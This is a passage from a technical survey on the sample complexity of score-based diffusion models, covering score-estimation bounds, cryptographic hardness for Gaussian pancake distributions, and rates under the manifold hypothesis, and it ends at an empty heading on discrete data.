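Block, Mroueh and Rakhlin (2020), in *Generative Modeling with Denoising Auto-Encoders and Langevin Sampling*, gave the first finite-sample bounds for scores learned by denoising. Up to constants and logarithms, they bound the squared score error by the square of the Rademacher complexity of the function class used in training. This complexity measures how well the best-matching function in the class fits random signs attached to n points, averaged per point. It is close to zero if the class is too small to fit random patterns.

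The class of all bounded functions with a given Lipschitz constant has a squared complexity of order n^(−2/d), while neural networks with bounded weight norms have one of order 1/n. With constants set to 1, reaching a squared error of 0.1 at d = 100 thus takes 10^50 samples for the Lipschitz class and ten for the networks. The 1/n rate holds only if a network in the class fits the training data well. The n^(−2/d) rate is faster than the minimax rate n^(−2/(d+4)) for clean data because Block and colleagues estimate the score at a fixed positive noise level, which is easier.

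Block and colleagues use the usual score error. The weak part of their result is the step from scores to samples. They analysed Langevin dynamics run at one noise level after another, and their bound on the W2 distance contains the term ε^(1/(4d)), where ε is the root mean squared score error. At d = 10, ε must be 10^(−40) to bring this term down to 0.1. They suspected that an exponential dependence on d was unavoidable without further assumptions. Two years later, Chen and colleagues avoided it for the reverse process by proving a TV bound proportional to the score error.

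### Counting networks instead of densities

Gupta, Parulekar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Diffusion Model Training*, count parameters instead of bounding norms. Their networks are fully connected, with units that output max(0, z) for an input z, and no weight is larger than Θ. Training finds the exact minimiser of the denoising loss within this class, separately at each noise level that the sampler visits. If the class contains a good enough approximation to every score, their theorem says that, up to further logarithms,

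n = d² P D log Θ log³(1/γ) / ε³

samples are enough with probability 99%. The output is then within a TV of ε of a distribution whose W2 distance from the data is at most γ times the root mean squared length of a data vector.

The factor P D log Θ is roughly the logarithm of the number of networks left after rounding every weight to a fine grid, and the number of samples needed to rule out all the bad ones grows with this logarithm. If a network's error exceeds ε/σ_t on a fraction q of the noised data, ruling it out takes about d/(ε²q) samples. Its average loss exceeds that of the true score by at least ε²q/σ_t², and this excess has to be detected despite the regression targets scattering around the score by about √d/σ_t. The excess and the squared scatter both scale as 1/σ_t², so σ_t cancels, and low noise levels need no more samples than high ones.

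This argument limits how often the learned score is far off, but not by how much. Gupta and colleagues show that controlling the mean squared error takes more samples. Suppose the data on a line come from a standard Gaussian with probability 0.999 and from a second one, centred at either −10,000 or +10,000, with probability 0.001. About 90% of the time, a hundred samples contain no point from the second Gaussian, so they can't be used to tell which side it is on. A wrong guess gives a mean squared score error of about 0.001 × 10,000² = 100,000. But the two candidate distributions differ by a TV of 0.001, so the mistake hardly affects the generated samples.

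They therefore measure the error by a quantile, requiring it to be below ε/σ_t except on a small fraction of the noised data. If that fraction is ε/N at each of the sampler's N steps, a path of the true reverse process avoids all large errors with probability at least 1 − ε. Girsanov's theorem then applies to those paths.

The power of ε in the theorem is doubtful, because the two lemmas that Gupta and colleagues combine give an exponent of 5 as printed, not 3. The number of steps N is of order d/ε², so the permitted fraction q is about ε³/d, and substituting this into d/(ε²q) gives d²/ε⁵ instead of d²/ε³. With the same q, the best network in the class must have a mean squared error below about ε⁵/(dσ_t²), which is 3 × 10^(−9)/σ_t² for ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072.

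Consider a network for CIFAR-10 pictures with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Its weight matrices have 3,072 × 1,000, 1,000 × 1,000 and 1,000 × 3,072 entries, and together with 5,072 constant terms this makes P ≈ 7.15 million and D = 3. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.01, Θ = 10 and the remaining constants set to 1, the theorem gives n ≈ 5 × 10^19, or 5 × 10^21 with the exponent 5. Gupta and colleagues also translate the earlier bound of Block and colleagues into their setting, where it becomes

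d^(5/2) (Θ²P)^D √D / (γ³ε²).

For the same network this is about 3 × 10^43, mostly because the depth D appears in the exponent.

Both numbers are far below the 10^1538 samples that the minimax rate gives for smoothness s = 2, and far above the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10. The newer bound grows like d³ if the network's width stays fixed, and like d⁴ if the width grows in proportion to d, because P then grows like d². Nobody has shown that a network of this size can approximate the scores of photographs to the required accuracy.

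Practical training does not find the exact empirical risk minimiser either, and *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Diffusion Model Training Without Empirical Risk Minimizer* (Gaur, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that it does. The paper splits the score error into statistical, approximation and optimisation parts, and obtains a sample complexity of order ε^(−4) without the exponential dependence on network parameters found in earlier analyses. This power of ε lies between those given by the two readings of the bound by Gupta and colleagues.

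### Why smooth densities do not fit into small networks

The polynomial bounds are consistent with the exponential ones because a small network cannot represent the score of every smooth density, as a counting argument shows. In the rippled densities behind the lower bounds, a TV of ε requires ripples about ε high and ε^(1/s) wide. This gives ε^(−d/s) cells, and the logarithm of the number of clearly different densities is of the same order. Only about e^(P D log Θ) networks are distinguishable, and one network cannot be close to two clearly different scores, so P D log Θ must be at least ε^(−d/s), ignoring constants. With s = 2 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 10^5 at d = 10 and 10^50 at d = 100.

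Oko and colleagues need the same sizes for their spline networks, so the count is close to tight. With P = 10^50, d = 100, and D and the logarithms set to 1, the theorem of Gupta and colleagues gives n = 10^57, compared with 10^52 from the minimax rate. The polynomial bound therefore still suffers from the curse of dimensionality when P is as large as smooth densities require. The theorem also requires a finer approximation than ε, so the bound it gives is actually higher than 10^57.

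Whether n grows exponentially with d therefore depends on whether P does. The theorems in this section give a real improvement for families of distributions with small P, and P has been proved small for a few families.

### Densities whose scores need few parameters

Cole and Lu (2024), in *Score-Based Generative Models Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, write the density as a standard Gaussian times a correction, p(x) ∝ exp(−‖x‖²/2 + f(x)). The score at noise level t is then

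(−x + e^(−t) A_t(x)) / σ_t²,

where A_t(x) is the average of y = e^(−t) x + σ_t u over Gaussian vectors u, weighted by e^(f(y)). If f is zero, A_t(x) = e^(−t) x and the formula gives −x, the score of the Gaussian. A network that approximates f can be a building block for one that approximates the score: it evaluates f at many shifted copies of the input, takes exponentials, averages and divides.

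The main example takes f from the Barron class, which contains functions that a one-hidden-layer network of unlimited width can represent with a bounded total weight. If the total weight is 1, about 1/ε² units are enough to approximate f to within εR on a ball of radius R, regardless of the dimension d. For ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, that is 100 units with d + 2 parameters each, or about 307,000 parameters.

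The exponent of ε in the sample complexity also does not depend on d. Cole and Lu describe it as about 10, though it is at least 16 in the proposition. The other factors do depend on d. For a mixture of two Gaussians of unit variance, the bound is at least of order e^(d/2) ε^(−24), and e^(d/2) is 5 × 10^21 at d = 100 and about 10^667 at d = 3,072. The theorem's sample complexity is therefore still exponential in d, despite the paper's title, and Cole and Lu leave open whether the prefactors can be made polynomial. Their tail condition also excludes narrow components, because their formula requires each component's variance to exceed about two thirds of the standard Gaussian's.

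For the same mixture, a better-matched network removes the exponential factor. If the two components have equal weight and centres μ and −μ, the score at noise level t is

μ_t tanh(μ_t · x) − x, with μ_t = e^(−t) μ.

This is the many-dimensional version of the two-point example, and its only unknowns are the d coordinates of μ. Shah, Chen and Klivans proved in 2023 that training a shallow network of this form learns the scores of two spherical Gaussians with polynomially many samples in polynomial time. Their proof also covers the optimisation, which they analyse at carefully selected noise levels.

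With more components, the exact score still has few parameters, but finding them is harder. Chewi and colleagues describe a 2025 algorithm by Gatmiry, Kelner and Lee for a broad class of mixtures, in which the component centres may themselves have any distribution, provided that k balls of radius R contain all of them and no region they occupy is too unlikely. Each component is a Gaussian of standard deviation σ in every direction. For an accuracy ε smaller than 1/d, 1/k and σ/R, the number of samples and the running time are of order

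(d log(1/ε))^a, with a = log(1/ε)^7 + ((R/σ) log(1/ε))^4,

up to constants in the exponent. This growth is quasi-polynomial, since the exponent rises with a power of log d instead of d. The advantage appears only in very high dimensions. With constants set to 1 and ε = 1/d, the term log(d)^7 falls below d/2, the corresponding exponent for densities of smoothness 2, only when d exceeds about six billion.

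The value of this result is its generality. In 2025, Diakonikolas and Kane found an algorithm that learns to sample from a mixture of k spherical Gaussians with bounded centres in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, but it relies on the algebraic structure of Gaussians and does not use scores. Chewi and colleagues extended the score-based algorithm so that it also returns approximate values of the density.

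### Polynomials in the exponent

In polynomial exponential families, the logarithm of the density is a polynomial of degree m in the d coordinates plus a fixed term that makes the tails decay. The unknown parameters are the polynomial's C(d+m, m) − 1 coefficients, one for each nonconstant monomial of degree at most m. For m = 3 and d = 100, this is 103 × 102 × 101 / 6 − 1 = 176,850.

The table compares this count with two others. The first row is for ten spherical Gaussians of known width, which have ten centres and nine free weights. The last row gives the number of splines needed to approximate a density of smoothness 2 with an error of 0.1.

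| Family | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten spherical Gaussians | 109 | 1,009 | 30,729 |
| Cubic polynomial in the exponent | 285 | 176,850 | 4.8 billion |
| Smoothness 2, error 0.1 | 10^5 | 10^50 | 10^1536 |

A model with P unknown parameters typically takes about P/ε² samples to learn. For the ten Gaussians at d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3 million. The general bound of Gupta and colleagues, with the same P and with D and the logarithms set to 1, is larger by a factor of d²/ε, or about 10^8. The very large sample counts this bound gives for images may therefore be due mostly to its generality.

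*Provable benefits of score matching* (Pabbaraju, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2023) studies polynomial exponential families because their normalising constant is hard to compute. Maximum likelihood needs this constant, and the paper proves that, for m = 7, no polynomial-time algorithm can evaluate the likelihood and its gradient unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The score does not contain the constant. It is also linear in the coefficients, so the score matching loss is quadratic in them and its minimiser solves a system of linear equations.

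They prove that the squared error in the coefficients falls like 1/n, with a factor polynomial in d for fixed m, but only once n is sufficiently large. Smedira, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Bounds for Learning with Score Matching*, give the first bounds for finite n. They recover the coefficients of the maximal terms, those whose variables are not all contained in a larger term, to a squared error of ε from about

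d^(m+1) M* / ε²

samples, where M* depends on the degree, the size of the coefficients and the weight of the tails. At d = 100, m = 3 and ε = 0.1, the explicit factors alone give 10^10. If the tails come from a fixed term of the kind that Pabbaraju and colleagues use, the tail scale in M* can itself grow in proportion to d. The bound remains polynomial for a fixed degree, but with a much higher power. If no variable appears in a term with a power above 1, they recover all the coefficients, at the price of d^(2m+1) in place of d^(m+1).

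These two results concern the score of the clean data, whereas a diffusion model needs the scores of the noised data. Pabbaraju and colleagues also prove that sampling from the family is NP-hard, by encoding logic puzzles in the polynomial so that the density concentrates on the solutions. If a fast algorithm could compute the scores accurately at all noise levels, the reverse process would sample efficiently and solve the puzzles. Some of the noised scores must therefore be intractable, even though the clean score is a simple polynomial whose coefficients are easy to learn. A small network that represents the score at t = 0 does not guarantee that small networks can represent the scores at higher noise levels.

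### When samples suffice but computation does not

Even if small networks represent the scores at every noise level, training may be unable to find them. Song (2024) proves this in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* for distributions known as Gaussian pancakes. These are standard Gaussians in every direction except one hidden direction u, along which the probability sits in thin, evenly spaced layers with weights that follow a Gaussian. If the surrounding Gaussian has variance 1, the layers are √(2π)/γ apart, where γ is the spacing parameter, and each has a standard deviation of roughly σ, the thickness parameter.

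The score is −x + u g(u · x), so the only unknowns are the d coordinates of u and the one-variable function g. Common network types, such as residual networks, can approximate this score efficiently, and adding noise only makes the density's layers thicker. Song proves that if σγ stays bounded, a search over all directions finds u from a number of samples polynomial in d, γ and the inverse of the accuracy. But the number of directions to search grows exponentially with d, and so does the running time.

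No polynomial-time method can do much better if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers assume. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of finding particular points in one. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that a fast method for telling pancakes from a plain Gaussian would solve such problems, and Song shows that accurate scores would provide that method.

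His test relies on the fact that a diffusion sampler depends on the data only through its score estimates. Suppose the estimates are accurate for a pancake distribution and also close to −x, on average over Gaussian points, at every noise level. The theorem of Chen and colleagues then implies that the sampler's output is close to the pancake distribution. Applied with a standard Gaussian as the target, the same theorem implies that the output is close to that Gaussian. Both cannot hold if the two distributions are more than 1/2 apart in TV. The mean squared distance between the estimates and −x must therefore be at least of order 1/log d for pancakes, but it is smaller for Gaussian data. The test draws Gaussian points, averages the squared distance over them and compares the result with a threshold. It sets very large score estimates to zero, because the estimates may be erratic between the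 layers, where the data give no information.

A score error of order 1/√(log d) is enough for this test. At d = 3,072 this is about 0.35 with the constant set to 1, so the problem is hard even without extreme precision. More samples do not help, because a polynomial-time algorithm can read only polynomially many of them.

Chewi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for mixtures with finitely many Gaussian components. A pancake distribution is a mixture with one flat component per layer, and dropping the outermost layers changes it very little. They prove that one could use an approximate density for such mixtures to tell pancakes from a plain Gaussian, by comparing it with the Gaussian density at a few dozen fresh samples. Accurate scores yield approximate densities, so estimating the scores must be hard too. Their proof requires a score error of 1/√(d log d), about 0.006 at d = 3,072,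 so it rules out less than Song's result. But their argument extends to any family of distributions whose densities are hard to approximate, provided the scores are regular enough.

The hardness depends on the parameters of the mixture:

| Parameter | Hard under lattice assumptions | Known to be tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing γ | At least 2√d, or (log d)^(1+c) under a stronger assumption | |
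| Thickness σ | At least one over a polynomial in d, with σγ below a constant | Exponentially small σ |
| Number of components k | At least d^c, or (log d)^(1+c) under a stronger assumption | Fixed k and fixed accuracy, if the components are well-conditioned |
| Shape of components | Flat in one hidden direction | Spherical, with bounded centres |

Here c is any positive constant. At d = 3,072, γ = 2√d is about 111, so the layers lie 0.023 apart in a Gaussian of standard deviation 1. Under the stronger assumption, γ only has to exceed log d ≈ 8 by a factor that grows with d, and the layers can be up to about 0.3 apart. The upper limit on σγ keeps the layers from blurring into a plain Gaussian. If σ is exponentially small, the points lie so close to exact layers that a classical lattice-reduction algorithm finds u in polynomial time.

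Gupta and colleagues' theorem covers pancakes, which satisfy its main assumption, so the exact minimiser of the training loss is accurate on them after polynomially many samples. But the cryptographic results imply that no fast algorithm can find a network that does nearly as well on this family. Therefore, if the training procedure that Gaur and colleagues analyse runs in polynomial time, either their assumptions exclude pancakes or the lattice assumption is false. Song asks which natural conditions would exclude pancakes and still admit realistic data.

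There is no evidence that photographs or proteins contain such hidden layers, and a model that missed them would lose little in practice. Song observes that a generator could ignore the layers and output Gaussian noise, and no polynomial-time test could tell the difference without knowing u. The generator's TV error would still exceed 1/2. If the standard were that no efficient test can detect the error, generation would be easy here even though score estimation is hard. Under the usual standard of small TV error, the hardness of learning scores does not imply that learning a sampler is hard, since a sampler need not use scores. Chewi and colleagues list as an open problem whether learning to sample from Gaussian mixtures with many components is cryptographically hard.

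## Data on or near a low-dimensional set

The 3,072 coordinates of a 32×32 colour picture do not vary independently. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and moving a lamp in the scene changes thousands of values at once. The manifold hypothesis is that such data lie on or near a set whose dimension k is much lower than the number of coordinates d. If it holds, the number of training samples needed may grow exponentially with k instead of d, even if the set is not known in advance. Since 2023, theorists have proved this for diffusion models, first for flat subspaces and then for curved surfaces and fractals.

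### How the score splits on a subspace

Let the data be X_0 = A z, where z is a random vector with k coordinates and a density, and A is a d × k matrix whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors. The data then lie in a k-dimensional subspace. Write q_t for the density of z after noising to level t. The score of the noised data is

∇ log p_t(x) = A ∇ log q_t(Aᵀx) − (x − AAᵀx)/σ_t².

Here Aᵀx gives the k coordinates of x within the subspace, and AAᵀx is the point of the subspace nearest to x. The second term points from x toward that nearest point and grows as the noise falls. The first term is parallel to the subspace and contains the score of a k-dimensional density.

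The formula holds because Gaussian noise has independent components in orthogonal directions. Within the subspace, the noised vector is a noised version of z. In the other d − k directions, it is pure Gaussian noise of variance σ_t². The density is the product of the densities of these two parts, so its logarithm is a sum, and each part contributes one term to the gradient of that logarithm.

For example, if the two data points −1 and +1 lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, then at t = 0.05 and the point (0.5, 0.3), the horizontal component of the score is 4.7, the same as on the line. The vertical component is −0.3/0.095 ≈ −3.2 for any distribution on the axis. If the axis were in a space of 3,072 dimensions, 3,071 components would have this form.

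The only unknown in the second term is the subspace, and k data points almost surely span it, because z has a density. The statistical difficulty is therefore all in estimating the k-dimensional score. Even the empirical score has the correct second term, because the squared distance from x to a shrunken training point is the squared distance from x's projection onto the subspace to that point, plus the squared distance from x to the subspace. The distance to the subspace is the same for every training point, so it cancels in the weights.

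### A network with a bottleneck

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Score Approximation, Estimation and Distribution Recovery of Diffusion Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, built this split into a network of the form

(V f(Vᵀx, t) − x)/σ_t².

The trainable d × k matrix V compresses x to k numbers, the network f processes them, and V expands the result back to d dimensions. The term −x bypasses f through a shortcut. Image denoisers often have a similar layout, but in this network the bottleneck width must equal k.

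The proof assumes that the density of z has two continuous derivatives and sub-Gaussian tails, and that its score is Lipschitz at every noise level. If generation stops at noise level δ, the squared score error averaged over noise levels is at most of order

(n^(−2/(k+5)) + d n^(−(k+3)/(k+5)))/δ,

up to logarithms and factors that depend on k. The ambient dimension appears only in the second term, which shrinks much faster. With k = 10, d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, the two terms in the bracket are about equal, at 0.24 and 0.26, and for larger n the first dominates.

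Lowering δ brings the noised data closer to the clean data but increases the score error. At the δ that best balances the two, the TV distance between the output and the noised data, measured within the subspace, is of order n^(−1/(2(k+5))), as is the W2 distance between the noised and clean data. With constants set to 1, an error of 0.1 then requires 10^(2(k+5)) samples, or 10^30 for k = 10. The minimax TV rate for smoothness 2 in ten dimensions gives 10^7. The theorem removes d from the exponent, but its dependence on k is far from optimal.

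### Curved surfaces

On a curved surface the split is only approximate. If the data are uniform on a circle of radius 1 in the plane, the score at a point at distance r from the centre is radial, and at low noise it is close to

(e^(−t) − r)/σ_t² − 1/(2r).

The first term pulls the point back to the circle. The second comes from the circle's curvature. There is more room outside the circle than inside, so the noise spreads the density more thinly outside. At t = 0.01, the first term typically has magnitude about 7 and the second about 0.5, and the gap widens as the noise decreases.

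A k-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like k-dimensional space near each of its points, as a sphere looks like a plane. Theorems about manifolds also assume limits on how sharply the set bends and how closely it approaches itself. The usual measure of both is the reach, the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the set has a unique nearest point on it. The reach of a circle is its radius, and the reach of two parallel sheets is half the gap between them.

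De Bortoli's 2022 analysis took an accurate score for granted, and its bound grows exponentially with the diameter of the manifold, as *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) points out. Tang and Yang (2024), in *Adaptivity of diffusion models to manifold structures*, proved a rate for learned scores. For a density of smoothness s on the manifold, the W1 error is at most of order

d^(s+k/2) n^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)).

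The power of n is optimal for a k-dimensional density, but the factor in front is about 10^24 when d = 3,072, k = 10 and s = 2. Offsetting this factor takes about 10^114 times as many samples.

Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024), in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, removed this factor. The obstacle was that noise in d dimensions has length about σ_t√d, or 55σ_t for d = 3,072, so a noised point x is far from the manifold even when the noise in each coordinate is small. However, the score at x is determined by how probable each clean point y is given x, and comparing y with the true starting point X_0 involves the noise Z only through its inner product with X_0 − y. For a fixed y, this inner product is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖X_0 − y‖, whatever d is. Bounding it for all points of the manifold at once increases the bound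 by only a factor of about √k and some logarithms. With high probability, the clean points that could have produced x therefore lie within about σ_t√(k log(1/σ_t) + log n) of X_0 at low noise, a distance that does not depend on d.

The resulting W1 error is n^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)) for k ≥ 3, up to powers of log n, if log d is at most of order log n. The manifold must be bounded, with a reach above a fixed constant, and the density on it must lie between two positive constants. The manifold must also be smoother than the density, with at least k(s+1)/(k−2) bounded derivatives. For s = 2, that is 3.75 when k = 10 and 9 when k = 3. The lower bound on the density again rules out well-separated clusters on the same surface, and Azangulov and colleagues do not know whether this bound is necessary.

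Their estimator is a neural network built around quantities computed directly from the data. It selects some training points as anchors and finds, for each one, the linear space spanned by its differences from nearby training points. Each space has only about log n dimensions, and small networks learn the score within it. At low noise the number of anchors is about n^(k/(2s+k)), or 100,000 for k = 10, s = 2 and n = 10^7. An ordinary sparse network receives all d coordinates and has to find these spaces by training, and the bound on its squared score error is d times larger. If this made the W1 error √d times larger, the network would need about 10^8 times as many samples to reach the same error in this example.

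For k ≤ 2, the method uses the empirical score instead of a neural network. The resulting sampler returns slightly blurred training points, yet it achieves the optimal W1 rate of n^(−1/2). *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) revisits the W1 problem to state the dependence on d explicitly.

### Several subspaces, and sets of fractional dimension

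Pictures of cats and pictures of ships may lie on different low-dimensional sets. Wu and Cai model such data as lying on M subspaces, each of dimension at most k. They assume that the data has sub-Gaussian tails within each subspace, that the intersections have zero probability, and that each subspace holds a share of the data not much below 1/M. They do not require the density to be smooth or bounded below, so clusters may be arbitrarily far apart.

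The score is then a weighted average of M scores, each of which splits as above. The weight of a subspace is the probability that the noised point came from it. Wu and Cai first find the subspaces by clustering, which takes about M²k log n samples if the subspaces are sufficiently separated. They then estimate each k-dimensional score with a Gaussian kernel and set it to zero where the estimated k-dimensional density is too low. Cai and Li instead apply such a threshold to the density in all d coordinates, which for pictures sets the estimate to zero almost everywhere.

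For k > 2, the exponent in their result comes from balancing the error in the estimated score against the error from stopping the sampler early. At noise variance τ, the squared score error is of order 1/(nτ^(k/2+1)), so its integral from τ to 2τ is of order 1/(nτ^(k/2)). Its contribution to W1 is √τ times the square root of this integral, as in the proof of Oko and colleagues, or n^(−1/2) τ^(1/2−k/4). Stopping at τ adds an error of order √τ. The two errors are equal at τ = n^(−2/k), where both are n^(−1/k). The sampler therefore stops when the noise is about as wide as the typical distance between neighbouring training points, which is also of order n^(−1/k).

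The full bound is of order d M^(3/2) n^(−1/max(k,2)). Offsetting the factor d multiplies the number of samples by d^k, which is about 10^35 for k = 10 and d = 3,072. Wu and Cai believe that this factor is an artifact of their proof. In a simulation with 128 subspaces of dimension 3 in 48 dimensions and 50,000 samples, the score error grew as the noise τ fell, roughly at the theorem's predicted rate of τ^(−2.5). A bound in the ambient dimension would give τ^(−25).

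Real data need not form smooth surfaces, but Minkowski dimension can describe less regular sets too. A set has Minkowski dimension k if the number of balls of radius r needed to cover it grows like r^(−k) as r shrinks, and k can be a fraction. For example, suppose we cut the unit interval into five equal parts, keep two, and repeat this inside every remaining part. After j rounds there are 2^j pieces of length 5^(−j), so the limiting set has dimension log 2/log 5 ≈ 0.43.

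Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, use a refinement called the Wasserstein dimension, which also depends on how the probability is spread over the set and can be smaller. They assume little more than a finite moment of the data and prove that a diffusion model with a suitable neural network has a Wasserstein error of about n^(−1/k), where k is this dimension. The constant factor may depend on d. For k > 2 and a density with any smoothness s > 0, this rate is slower than n^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)), although they describe their rates as sharper than earlier ones for manifolds.

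They also trained diffusion models on pictures with a controlled k. An image generator produced 11,000 pictures from each of three ImageNet classes, with all but k = 10 or k = 100 of its 128 inputs fixed at zero. At every training set size from 1,000 to 10,000, the model for k = 10 had a much lower (better) Fréchet Inception distance, a standard measure of image quality, than the model for k = 100. This agrees with the direction the theory predicts, but the experiment cannot confirm a rate. All models trained for 50 passes through their data, so those with the largest training set also received ten times as many updates as those with the smallest. The distance was computed from only 256 generated pictures, which makes it too high even for a perfect model, and more so when the pictures are more varied.

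*Score Approximation for Diffusion Models on Arbitrary Low-Dimensional Structures* (2026) studies how large the network must be. It compares two fractal distributions in 32 dimensions that had the same Minkowski dimension, 0.86, although one lay along a line and the other needed a plane. The error fell with network width in nearly the same way for both. It would have fallen twice as steeply for the first if the dimension of the surrounding line or plane determined the necessary width, so the Minkowski dimension was the better predictor.

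| Work | Data | Score estimate | Distance | Rate, up to logarithms | Where d still enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | One subspace, Lipschitz score on it | Network with bottleneck k | TV within the subspace, W2 | n^(−1/(2(k+5))) | A faster-falling term of the score error |
| Tang and Yang | Manifold, density with smoothness s | Network | W1 | n^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)) | Factor d^(s+k/2) |
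| Azangulov and colleagues | The same, with a smoother manifold, k ≥ 3 | Small networks in a scaffold | W1 | n^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)) | Logarithms only |
| Wu and Cai | M subspaces, no smoothness | Kernel formula | W1 | n^(−1/max(k,2)) | Factor d |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Any set of dimension k, finite moment | Network | Wasserstein | n^(−1/k) | Possibly in the constant |

### Finding the set before the distribution on it

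Locating a smooth manifold takes fewer samples than learning how the data are distributed on it. Every sample lies exactly on the manifold, so a polynomial surface through neighbouring samples follows it closely. With k = 10 and n = 10^7, neighbours are about 0.2 apart, and the polynomial's error is about 0.2^4 = 0.0016 for a manifold with β = 4 bounded derivatives. This error scales as n^(−β/k), which Azangulov and colleagues quote as the minimax rate for manifold estimation. The distribution is harder to learn because it must be estimated from the number of samples in each region, which fluctuates randomly. For a density of smoothness 2, the best W1 error at the same n is about 0.03.

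The training loss also penalises errors in the subspace heavily at small t. If the network's subspace is tilted by 0.01 radians, a data point at distance 1 from the origin has a score error of about 0.01/σ_t² in the perpendicular direction. This is 0.5 at t = 0.01 and 50 at t = 0.0001, whereas the error along the subspace does not grow in this way when the k-dimensional score is Lipschitz. Chen, Huang and colleagues use this amplification to prove that V converges to the true subspace. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same order during training, with the network aligning to the geometry before it estimates the rest of the score.

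*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that a diffusion model whose scores are accurate only at a coarse scale approaches a substitute distribution at nearly the parametric rate, n^(−1/2). The density of the substitute is within constant factors of the data density throughout a neighbourhood of the manifold of width about n^(−β/(4k)). The samples are therefore new points that cover the whole manifold, and the result requires no smoothness of the data density. But the neighbourhood is narrow only if the manifold is very smooth, with β large relative to k. At k = 10 and n = 10^7, its width is 0.2 for β = 4 and 0.0003 for β = 20. The constant factors also allow large errors in the distribution. If the substitute density is between half and twice the true one, the total variation distance between them can be as large as 1/3.

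A very inaccurate score can still lead samples to the right set. Suppose the network underestimates the pull towards a subspace by 25% at all noise levels. The reverse SDE then gives a variance of about 4t in each perpendicular direction at low noise, instead of the correct 2t. The samples still converge to the subspace as t falls to zero, and their typical distance from it is only √2 times too large. For d = 3,072 and k = 30, however, Girsanov's theorem gives a KL bound of nearly 1,000 for this error if generation runs from t = 1 to t = 0.0001, and a KL bound above 2 gives no useful bound on the TV distance.

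*Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* (2026) proves more generally that diffusion models recover the data manifold exactly even when the relative error of the score does not vanish and the time steps are not small, although the distribution on the manifold may be wrong. An image model with this error would produce convincing pictures but too many of some kinds and too few of others, which cannot be detected by judging samples one at a time.

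### Sampling steps that follow k

*Linear Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) proves that the number of sampling steps needed also adapts to the intrinsic dimension k, growing about linearly with it. In the bound of Benton and colleagues, the step error depends on how much uncertainty about the clean point the reverse process has to remove, which is proportional to d for general data. For data on a k-dimensional subspace, only k directions are uncertain. The rest of the score still changes quickly during a step, but it is linear in x, so a sampler that holds the predicted clean point fixed during a step, instead of the score, integrates it exactly.

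Replacing d with k in the step count d/ε² gives 3,000 steps for k = 30 and ε = 0.1, compared with about 300,000 for d = 3,072. Azangulov and colleagues use a much larger step count in their theorem, because they need it only to show that the W1 bound does not depend on d. As printed, it is n^((2s+k)/(s+1)), or about 10^33 for k = 10, s = 2 and n = 10^7.

### How much the exponent k explains

All of these rates are still exponential in k. The following sample sizes are for a W1 error of 0.1, with constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored:

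| Intrinsic dimension k | No smoothness | Smoothness s = 1 | Smoothness s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^6 | 46,000 |
| 30 | 10^30 | 10^16 | 2 × 10^11 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^51 | 5 × 10^34 |

The first column follows from the rate n^(−1/k) of Wu and Cai and of Chakraborty and colleagues. A copy of the training set also attains this rate, just as it attains the corresponding rate in d dimensions. A copy cannot achieve the results in the other two columns, but those results require the smoothness and density conditions of the manifold theorems.

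The error of 0.1 is also a loose target. Azangulov and colleagues scale the data to a diameter of at most 1. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 picture are about 111 apart, so 0.1 corresponds to about 11. Spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates, that is 26 brightness steps out of 256 in each. For the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 and k = 30, the rates give a W1 error of 0.70 without smoothness and 0.38 with s = 2, compared with at most 1 for a program that always returns the same picture.

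The rates give an error of 0.1 from 50,000 samples only if the intrinsic dimension k is at most about 5 without smoothness, or about 10 with smoothness s = 2. Measured values of k for image datasets are in the tens. Low intrinsic dimension therefore removes most of the gap between the worst case and practice, but the remaining gap is still many orders of magnitude. Closing it requires assuming more structure or analyzing particular distributions instead of the worst one. For example, exact calculations for one simple type of network with data on a subspace give a sample size proportional to k, in work related to *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (2026).

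### Data that are only near the set

Photographs contain sensor noise, so they cannot lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface. If the data are A z plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ in every direction perpendicular to the subspace, the part of the score that points towards the subspace becomes −(x − AAᵀx)/(e^(−2t)ρ² + σ_t²). Only one more number, ρ, has to be learned, and Wu and Cai expect their method to extend to this case. Azangulov and colleagues cite later work that extends the intrinsic-dimension rates to data near a manifold.

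Leaving out the noise adds at most about ρ√(d − k) to a model's W1 error, which is 0.43 if ρ is one brightness step, compared with a diameter of 111. In TV, however, a model without the noise is at distance 1 from the data. If the noise distribution is unknown and has no simple structure, learning it in TV is again a d-dimensional problem.

### Discrete data

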